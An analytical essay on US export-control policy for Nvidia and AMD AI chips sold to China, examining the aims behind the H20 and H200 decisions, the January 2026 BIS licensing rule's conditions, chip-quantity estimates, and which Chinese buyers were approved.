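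Trump himself talked mostly about the money. He recalled telling Huang "I want you to pay us as a country something", and dismissed the H20 as "obsolete". So revenue may explain the terms of the August deal better than the July decision to sell. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the fee was an unconstitutional tax on exports. He warned in Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) that charging to loosen controls would risk national security for tax revenue. His worry applies more to later decisions than to this one, because an official who has collected a fee once may start to count on it.

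### Steering chips to civilian users

Washington could also shape Chinese AI by steering chips towards civilian customers and away from the military. Supporters of that approach would give up a sale to avoid supplying the military, while supporters of dependence want as many important buyers as possible.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts that Washington should keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems, but calls cutting off the whole market "a cure worse than the disease". Officials also acted on concerns about how the H20 would be used. When they restricted the chip, they cited the risk that it would be used in a supercomputer. Huang said in August that they had approved it for companies that weren't on the Entity List.

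Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, doubts that the controls were ever about the military. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the controls were really about economic competition in consumer and business AI. China's army, he said, would get the AI it wanted whether or not Washington allowed H20 sales. He is probably right that an army can find enough chips for a small project. If Chinese companies bought 500,000 H20s and diverted 1% of them to the army, it would have 5,000, enough for more than 600 servers. But an army that wanted to run AI on a large scale would need many more, and it would have to compete for them with China's internet companies.

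Enforcement is the practical difficulty, because American officials struggle to check how anyone uses a chip inside China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a February memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), explains that buyers can move chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and that many Chinese firms serve both civilian and military customers.

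Stricter checks on how chips are used can also weaken China's dependence. Tang and Tran point out that inspections and reporting requirements raise China's fear of espionage, which gives its companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Some members of the institute's working group favour chips that can report roughly where they are, which would help inspectors find diverted ones. But Beijing was already asking whether the H20 allowed hidden access, which Nvidia denied. If American officials required tracking, Huawei could advertise that its chips don't report to anyone in the United States.

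### Do sales take customers from Huawei?

Sacks's argument works only if Nvidia chips replace Huawei chips. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make 400,000. Without Nvidia, Huawei sells all 400,000, and buyers go without the other 600,000. If Nvidia sells them those 600,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has two and a half times as many chips. Nvidia would take sales from Huawei only if it sold more than 600,000.

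China seems to have been in this position. Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of its demand. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, which would have been nearly 900,000 chips at the roughly $9,000 each implied by the earlier comparison with the H200. The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed, but the shortage was clearly large. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories would make that year.

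Sacks disagreed with Lutnick about the supply. In August 2025 he criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. The disagreement matters because the argument for displacing Huawei is strong only if Chinese factories have chips to spare.

Asia Society's essay in favour of strict controls adds that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei's scarce chips become available for export, which can help Chinese companies compete with American ones. Bessent defended the H20 deal by saying that he didn't want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, but sales to China could help Huawei build one.

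Supporters of sales have two good replies. Competition can hurt Huawei even before it loses any orders, because a rival forces down the high prices it can charge during a shortage. And the most skilled Chinese developers would use Nvidia's chips for their hardest work, so Huawei would learn less from them even if it sold every chip it made. For example, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after it failed to train R2 on Huawei's. Huawei probably lost a demanding tester of its software, but DeepSeek was able to get on with its model, so sales that slow Huawei in this way would also speed up DeepSeek.

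ITIF makes two claims in its article on the H200 that are hard to reconcile. It argues that the chips won't help China much because China already has surplus computing capacity, and also that Chinese companies want the H200 strongly enough for sales to keep them "on the hook". A surplus of the wrong chips and a shortage of good ones could explain the demand, but then the H200 would help China.

### How good a chip should China get?

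Better chips are more likely to keep developers on American technology, so the dependence argument, taken alone, supports selling China Nvidia's best chip. In August 2025 Nvidia was asking for permission to sell China chips from Blackwell, its newest generation. But Lutnick had said in July 2025 that China would get only America's "fourth best" chip, and in April 2026 he told senators that the United States would not sell China its best chips "under any circumstance", according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026). That limit must come from another aim, most likely a relative cap.

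Quartz reports that Lutnick also said he wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would keep choosing American chips. This limit differs from "fourth best", which rises whenever Nvidia releases a better generation, even if Huawei has made no progress. To stay one step ahead of Huawei, officials have to offer a better chip only when Huawei does. The December 2025 plan to keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best American chips resembles the "fourth best" limit. Thompson welcomed the plan as a return to the sliding scale, which Sullivan had abandoned in 2022.

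In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed tying the limit to Chinese production. The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities, and would cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's. The committee hoped this would prolong China's dependence while limiting its most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours later estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. That puts China at around 6% of the American total, so the proposal would leave room for some sales.

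This is the most coherent version of the dependence policy, because it specifies how much Chinese AI may gain from the chips. It is also hard to carry out, because officials would have to know how good Huawei's chips are, and they couldn't agree even on how the H20 compared with them. The same House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had written in July that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Five days later, Lutnick called the H20 comparable to Huawei's best chips.

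### Can dependence last if Beijing wants to end it?

American officials can allow chip sales to China, but the Chinese government decides how many chips its companies may buy. Rhodium Group noted after the H20 reversal that keeping China dependent on American chips does not fit with China's "mission to shed itself of US dependencies". China had that goal before the chip controls began, so lifting the controls probably wouldn't change it.

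Tang and Tran reached a similar conclusion about the H200 in February 2026. They found that sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, but that the policy "does not appear to be altering China's push to indigenize its AI stack". They expected the imports to be a "temporary bridge" that gave Chinese chipmakers time to expand. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, had also called the H20 a bridge.

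According to their memo, Beijing was reportedly allowing some companies to import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, under a 70:30 ratio. A company that wants more chips from Nvidia then has to order more from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. This is a particular problem for the dependence argument, because sales meant to take customers away from Chinese chipmakers would bring them customers instead.

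Tang and Tran wrote only weeks after BIS issued the H200 rule, too early to see whether developers stayed with CUDA, so they inferred the likely result from what Beijing was doing. That is reasonable, but Beijing could change its policy if its AI companies fell too far behind.

When Trump announced the H200 decision, ITIF was already arguing that obstacles on both sides were undermining a sound strategy. It objected to the 25% fee and wanted Washington to use trade talks to win access to the Chinese market instead. The objection to the fee is correct, though limited. If Nvidia adds the fee to its price, Huawei's chips become relatively cheaper, and if Nvidia absorbs it, the company has less money for the research that ITIF wants the sales to fund.

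But Beijing discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, when no regulation required Nvidia to pay anything, so price was not its main concern. ITIF's remedy therefore depends on persuading China to open a market it is deliberately closing, and the United States would have to offer something valuable in return.

Beijing's resistance to American chips gives some support to the case for selling them. White House officials told Albergotti that China would have less reason to keep the chips out if they posed no threat to Huawei. Beijing's behaviour is good evidence that it thinks unrestricted imports would hurt its chipmakers. But restricting imports also lets China buy enough chips to relieve a shortage and refuse the rest, which gives its AI companies more compute without much lasting dependence.

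Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation", but that China was refusing the chips "because they want to prop up and subsidize Huawei" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). In May 2026, Huang said that Beijing had to decide how much of its market to protect and that he thought the market would open over time (Business Chief, *NVIDIA Q1 2026 Revenue Exceeds Expectations Amid AI Boom*). At the time, Nvidia was not expecting any revenue from selling data-centre chips to China.

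## Which aim does the January 2026 H200 rule serve?

The January 2026 rule fits the aim of a loose relative cap better than any other. It lets American companies apply to sell China the H200, a good chip from an older generation, in quantities that depend on how many of the chips American customers have bought. But some conditions shape who uses the chips, and one makes most sense as a way to raise money.

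President Trump announced the change in a Truth Social post on 8 December 2025 (Trump, 2025). He said he had told President Xi that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. He promised conditions that would protect national security, and said the policy would help American workers, manufacturers and taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He didn't say what effect he hoped the policy would have on Chinese AI.

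BIS issued the rule five weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". An exporter must certify that it meets the rule's conditions. If it doesn't, its application faces the old presumption of denial. BIS can also refuse an application that meets all the conditions.

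| Condition | Aim it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth | Relative cap | Keeps newer American generations out of China |
| China gets at most 50% of what U.S. customers have received of the same product | Relative cap | Ties Chinese purchases to American ones |
| Sales don't delay U.S. orders or take foundry capacity from U.S. users | Relative cap, or help for American buyers | Protects American supply |
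| No military users; buyers screen customers and list remote users | Shape | Selects users and uses |
| A laboratory in the United States tests the chips | Mostly revenue | Brings the chips through U.S. customs |
| Chinese firms abroad still face a presumption of denial | Shape | Controls where Chinese firms can use the chips |

The permission to sell helps keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but none of these conditions do. An official who cared mainly about dependence would have had no reason to limit the quantity, and BIS doesn't mention Huawei or the Chinese chip industry in the rule.

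### The limit on each chip

The H200 is well within both performance limits, but the limits exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, including the B30A, a reduced version that Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the B30A's performance at roughly 28,000 TPP, about half that of the B300. But McGuire points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A. The H200 could therefore be the better of the two for inference.

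The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited the rule to chips already on sale in the United States at publication, so Nvidia can't use it to sell a chip designed specially for China, as the H20 was. And since the limits are fixed numbers, China won't automatically get a better chip when Nvidia brings out a new generation. It would have under the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned.

The performance limits mostly make compute more expensive. IFP estimates that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost. How many such clusters they could build depends on how many chips they can get.

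### How many chips does the 50% limit allow?

Nvidia must show that the combined TPP of the H200s it sends to China will be no more than half that of the H200s it shipped for use in the United States between the chip's American launch and the date of the application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, this limits Nvidia to sending China half as many H200s as it shipped for U.S. use.

The limit is cumulative, not annual. If American customers had received 1.7 million H200s and China had already received 800,000, Nvidia could send China only 50,000 more.

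CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates the limit from Epoch AI's sales data. CNAS reckons that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025. It assumes that 85% went to American customers, because the United States has about that share of the world's AI compute outside China. So:

2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000 H200s in the United States

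1,700,000 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s for China

AMD's MI325X, the other chip CNAS expected BIS to approve, adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, which brings the total to almost 900,000. Each product has its own 50% limit, so the total grows if BIS licenses more products. If BIS allowed every eligible chip, including Nvidia's H100, CNAS estimates China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

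Other estimates differ mainly because they assume a different American share. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) uses 75% and gets about 817,000 chips, with one million as the likely maximum. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* counts all two million H200s as American sales and gets one million. CNAS's share is the most reasonable of the three, because Nvidia couldn't legally sell H200s to China but did sell some to other countries.

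The limit could also rise as American customers buy more H200s. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projects that it will rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. That would require American customers to buy 300,000 more each quarter. But IFP reports that Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. CNAS's assumption that the limit will barely move is much more plausible.

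BIS had approved the export of 879,868 chips by May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That total is so close to CNAS's estimate of the limit that officials may have been licensing up to it.

### How large a lead does the rule protect?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule's conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a relative cap with no margin, so China could have 99% as much computing power as the United States and still be under it. BIS also left itself some room to allow more. It added that it wanted to prevent outcomes "detrimental to U.S. national security interests", and an official could argue that a Chinese advantage in some kind of computing did no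 such harm.

Sullivan's standard of the largest possible lead would have required much more. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how well American labs used their chips' newest features. Even a 1.2-fold advantage would satisfy the rule's wording. If these ratios held for all compute in use, the earlier formula for lag, at 13-fold annual growth, would give a lead of about 14 months for a 21-fold advantage and less than one month for a 1.2-fold advantage.

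The 50% limit is stricter than that wording because it applies to an old product while American companies are buying many Blackwells. CNAS notes that if American compute keeps tripling each year and exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will grow again. So BIS set a very low standard but added a quantity limit that should keep China well below it.

The limit covers only licensed chips, though. The House Select Committee on the CCP had proposed holding China's total computing power to 10% of America's, which would have meant counting Huawei's chips too. Under the January rule, BIS doesn't have to reduce H200 sales if Huawei doubles its output or smugglers bring in more Blackwells.

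The same formula would also allow China far more compute if BIS applied it to better chips. McGuire calculates that a 50% limit on Nvidia's GB300 could let China buy 2.5 million of them in 2027. China would then install over 1,000% more compute that year than if it relied on its own chips. He had concluded in December, in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, that the H200 decision effectively ended the policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China.

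### American buyers first

The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. (A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs.) This condition supports a relative cap by protecting America's supply of compute. It also helps American buyers in a shortage, so even an official with no view about Chinese AI would have enough reason to include it. McGuire traces much of the wording to the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress that would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones.

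IFP examined whether Nvidia could meet the rule's condition on American supply. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP found only weak public evidence that selling those to China would reduce supply for American customers, most of whom wanted newer chips. But the Chinese price was reportedly about $27,000 a chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. If even one American customer wanted the chips at the Chinese price, IFP would count the sale as taking supply from the United States.

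Making new H200s for China is a different matter. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and the suppliers had sold all they could make in 2026. An H200 needs six stacks of it and a B200 needs eight, so memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s:

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

A B200 does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H200 in the 8-bit format that IFP uses for comparison. For each unit of compute that China gained, American customers would therefore lose about 1.7 units (0.75 × 2.3). This is an upper bound because it assumes that the supply of memory can't grow. Still, IFP concluded that new production for China would almost certainly take capacity from American customers.

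If BIS applied this condition strictly, Nvidia could probably sell its old stock to China but couldn't make more for that market.

### Who may use the chips?

The conditions on users are the clearest case of shaping. The exporter must certify that the chips aren't for military or intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also explain how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

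If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't share the weights of models trained on the chips with users the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from training a model on its H200s and publishing the weights, as many Chinese developers do. BIS doesn't discuss openly published models in the rule, so whether it intended this is unclear.

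In 2022, BIS refused nearly all Chinese buyers because it couldn't reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones. In 2026, it asked American exporters and their Chinese customers to make that distinction. CNAS finds this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and the security services. It also cites research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations it studied that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

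Compliance is also hard to check. CNAS says Huawei probably used the company Sophgo as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. IAPS says Nvidia has no "kill-switch" for an H200 once it is in China. It also says a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips at once has little reason to fear losing later licences. The threat of losing licences may still work on some buyers. Alibaba got only a fraction of the chips it asked for, so it has good reason to stay eligible for more.

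The House Select Committee on China urged the Commerce Department to enforce the ban on military use rigorously, even if that meant no H200s went to China. The committee had found that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that the Chinese military had since integrated DeepSeek into its systems. The committee put keeping chips from the military ahead of keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform.

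### Why do the chips have to pass through the United States?

Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the government can tax them when they arrive.

The U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Trump imposed a 25% import tariff instead, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He signed it on 14 January, the day before the H200 rule took effect. The tariff's stated purpose is to reduce America's reliance on foreign chips. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, industry and government, so the tariff falls almost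 entirely on chips that will be re-exported. Companies can often reclaim import duties on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this tariff.

It also describes the taxed chips narrowly. One group has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. The other has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, which fits AMD's MI325X. The MI325X must also have a TPP below 21,000 to qualify for case-by-case review, so BIS apparently set that limit just above a product already on the market.

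Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Sending the chip through an American laboratory first removes that presumption but doesn't change what the chip can do for Chinese AI. BIS could presumably have accepted tests by an approved laboratory in Taiwan, so requiring an American one is good evidence that revenue influenced the rule.

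The government's 25% share of chip sales would add little to federal revenue. IAPS puts the maximum at about $6.75 billion, assuming sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. That is 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive a legal challenge, but Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to bring one because the arrangement lets them sell the chips.

### Chinese firms outside China

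A Chinese company's application for H200s gets case-by-case review if the chips are for a data centre in Shenzhen, but faces a presumption of denial if they are for one in Malaysia.

McGuire sees an advantage in this restriction, which stops Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete with Amazon or Microsoft abroad. He also sees a drawback, because it ensures that the H200s go to data centres inside China, where developers can use them for training and other sensitive work. American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in Shenzhen, so a wish to monitor the chips can't explain the difference in treatment. The aim may be to protect American cloud companies, or BIS may have left the old policy in place wherever Trump's announcement didn't require a change.

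### Is the new limit 13, nine or six times higher?

Reports give several figures for how much the rule loosened the controls, because they compare different things.

| Figure | Comparison | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | The new TPP limit and the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule | 21,000 ÷ 1,600 = 13.1 |
| Nine times more, or almost ten times as much | The H200 and the same threshold | 15,832 ÷ 1,600 = 9.9 |
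| Over six times | The H200 and the H20 | 15,832 ÷ 2,375 = 6.7 |

McGuire has used 13, nine and six in different articles, while IFP writes "almost 10x". The 1,600 threshold makes the change look larger than it was in practice, because it applied only to chips with a high performance density. The H20 scores well above 1,600, yet Nvidia could sell it freely until April 2025. For a Chinese company that could previously buy only H20s, "over six times" is the most useful figure. All three of McGuire's figures are for single chips, so they don't measure how much total compute China would gain.

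### How much would the chips add to Chinese AI?

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued in December that the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand or several million chips of the H200's class. Before BIS wrote the rule, McGuire had estimated the effect of the larger number. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of Nvidia's output of computing power that year. China would then gain more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000, which by McGuire's count have nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI data centre.

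Under the 50% limit, China would get less than a third as many. If the same four companies shared 850,000 chips, each would have about 212,000, or roughly three-quarters of Colossus. That is still enough for very large training runs, but the limit is the main reason to call the rule a loose cap rather than the end of the cap.

Estimates of the relative boost from the permitted sales depend on how many chips China can make. CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the sales would add more than twice that. IFP's March report estimates that they would add about four times Chinese production, using a lower production figure and a limit of one million chips. If Epoch AI's much higher estimate of Huawei's output is right, the sales would only about double China's new supply for the year.

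IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 280,000 H200s, nearly a third of China's whole allowance, would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. It also calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. That is more than 8,000 users per chip, which is plausible only if most of them ask an occasional question, because the same chips could support far fewer users running AI agents all day.

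### Is the rule incoherent?

McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent". He argues that BIS will have to block most or all sales if it applies the conditions faithfully, and that the conditions won't address the dangers that led to the controls if it applies them loosely. He would prefer to ban all AI chip exports to China.

He is too pessimistic about the supply condition. According to IFP's analysis, Nvidia could probably have sold most of its existing stock without taking chips from American customers, so even a strict official could have approved several hundred thousand chips. His argument is much stronger for the condition on military use. The most likely buyers are companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented ties to China's security services. BIS also has few ways to prove that a certification is false, so an official who wanted to be certain that no chip would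 help the Chinese military would have to refuse every sale.

Officials could sensibly want to sell some chips, keep China behind and exclude the Chinese military at the same time, but BIS doesn't say which purpose comes first when they conflict. Suppose Tencent asks for 100,000 chips from Nvidia's existing stock. The sale would fit under the 50% limit and bring in revenue, but BIS couldn't be sure that the military would never use the chips. The rule leaves the decision to the officials who review the application. CNAS treats the rule as a statement of current policy more than a firm constraint, because the administration can change it or approve sales above the limit at any time.

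Tang and Tran saw a similar problem in the wider policy. While BIS was opening a way to sell H200s to China, members of Congress were trying to restrict Chinese companies' cloud access to advanced chips. Tang and Tran wrote that these moves together sent "mixed signals" about U.S. aims.

### Kessler's defence

Critics attacked the rule as soon as it came out. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing on 14 January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Kessler defended the rule in BIS's press release, saying that export controls should change as technology does. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, which is a fair reason to review old limits, but Chinese companies had nothing as good, and a chip's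 age matters less to them than how it compares with what else they can buy.

Kessler defended the policy differently before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He said there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports. He added that BIS had screened the buyers, required them to accept inspections and refused some orders, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). FDD replied that he hadn't said whether any inspections had taken place, and that even small sales would relieve a shortage while China moved to its own chips.

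His two defences are hard to combine. In January he said that H200 sales strengthen the American technology ecosystem. If that is right, very few shipments means the policy has achieved very little. In July he suggested it was reassuring that few chips had gone to China, which implies that the sales are a risk to keep small. The July defence fits a cap much better than it fits a plan to keep Chinese developers on American chips.

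## What happened to the H200 chips that were licensed?

BIS licensed almost 880,000 H200-class chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. By late October, Nvidia had probably sold China fewer than 130,000 H200s, and in November it stopped shipping them. The Chinese government did more than BIS to limit these sales.

### From application to licence

Demand for the H200 far exceeded supply when President Trump cleared it in December 2025. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million chips, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian-language account of Reuters reporting. Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

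BIS sent the applications to the State, Energy and Defense Departments, which had 30 days to comment. Trump had the final say. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* quotes an administration official promising that the review would not be "some perfunctory box we are checking".

The future buyers also suggested edits to the licence conditions. Early in 2026, Kessler sent a draft of the conditions to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Teter passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several U.S. agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A Commerce spokesperson replied, in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants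 gave feedback to US* (2026), that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. It isn't clear whether officials adopted any of the edits.

Some consultation is sensible, since a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a refusal. But Nvidia was the applicant, and the conditions were supposed to restrict the behaviour of the companies editing the draft. Kessler's request makes most sense if he wanted the sales to go ahead and needed to know which conditions would prevent them.

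### Who got how many chips?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing data on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the approvals cover 21 applications and run to 11 May.

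BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips the companies wanted, but the share varied widely by company. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS approved every chip Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD asked for, but only about 8% of Alibaba's request. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) breaks down some of the approvals by seller.

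| Buyer | From Nvidia | From AMD | Total approved | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 | All |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 | Not reported |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 | Not reported |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported | 75,000 | About 8% |
| Baidu | Not reported | Not reported | 43,000 | All |
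| BYD | Not reported | Not reported | 4,000 | All |

The repeated figure of 75,000 probably comes from a limit on each customer. Earlier in the year, officials considered letting each Chinese company buy 75,000 chips, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had privately told Nvidia they wanted, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. BIS seems to have adopted a version of this limit, since it approved the smaller requests from Baidu and BYD in full but cut Alibaba's from 950,000 to 75,000. The original plan counted AMD's chips towards the same limit, but BIS let Tencent, and apparently ByteDance, buy 75,000 from each seller.

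A limit per customer makes it harder for one Chinese developer to assemble a huge cluster, so it fits the aim of a relative cap on the best Chinese models. But the limit is loose, since 75,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed could do 10^26 operations in about 39 days. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

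The limit is a poor way to keep China dependent on American chips, because Alibaba wanted another 875,000 chips and would have to look for them elsewhere, including at Huawei. An official trying to keep the leading Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform would have given Alibaba a much larger allowance than Didi rather than a smaller one.

### Does the total fit the 50% limit?

The approved total almost matches the Center for a New American Security's estimate of the January rule's 50% limit. But each seller's products have separate limits, and the amounts approved for individual sellers don't match them.

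Mathur's figures include about 225,000 AMD chips. Each scores about 1.3 times as high as an H200, so together they equal nearly 300,000 H200s. The think tank had estimated AMD's limit at the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s. If the estimates are right, BIS approved about seven times as many AMD chips as the rule allowed. Nvidia's share of the approvals was at most 655,000 chips, well below its estimated limit of 850,000.

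AMD may have sold more chips in the United States than the think tank thought. Officials may also have expected buyers to use only part of their licences. If Tencent could fill one allowance of 75,000 with chips from either seller, as the earlier plan implied, its two licences would be alternatives, and the committee's total would overstate what China could buy. The published data don't show whether any of these explanations is correct.

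The total does fit under another limit, of about a million chips, which Trump's team set early in the process, according to The Business Times. Such a round number suggests that officials wanted to limit the overall quantity, but not that they had calculated how large an American lead it would preserve.

### How carefully did BIS check the buyers?

BIS approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, or 31% of the total. By the time Mast published the data, all four were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. McGuire called the proportion "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India.

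The timing makes three of these approvals easier to defend. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, but the Pentagon formally added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after BIS had approved their chips. However, the Pentagon had named those three companies in February, in a version of the list that it then withdrew. BIS could have asked the Defense Department about these companies, since the department takes part in licence reviews. BIS evidently gave the list little weight, because Tencent got twice as many chips as Alibaba.

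BIS had also stopped adding Chinese companies to its Entity List. At a July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that it had added none since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne notes that Reuters had reported that the Commerce Department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Checking buyers against the Entity List is less useful if flagged companies are left off it for the sake of trade diplomacy.

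BIS also approved companies whose offices reporters found empty. One was New Matrix, a 17-month-old company with permission to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. A New York Times investigation, carried in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), found an empty office at the company's listed address in Beijing. Two of its main owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Maginfra, another approved assembler, also had a deserted office. Analysts told the newspaper that Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military.

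An empty office doesn't prove that either firm is a front, because the firm might work elsewhere. But an assembler handles the chips before the final customer does, so BIS needs to know who controls the assembler. Teter told the committee that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use both firms. When investigators raised reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

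Moving a chip from one Chinese company to another doesn't change China's total compute, so it matters little if the policy aims to cap the country's compute, but it would defeat a policy of supplying civilian companies while keeping chips from the army. In October, according to Reuters reporting cited by Khaleej Times, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on a U.S. export blacklist. It is unclear whether those chips came from a licensed shipment.

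Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up approvals. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The sources are anonymous, and an agency head may have good reasons to overrule an objection. But if they are right, Kessler saw slow sales as a problem, which is odd for an official whose main aim is to hold China back.

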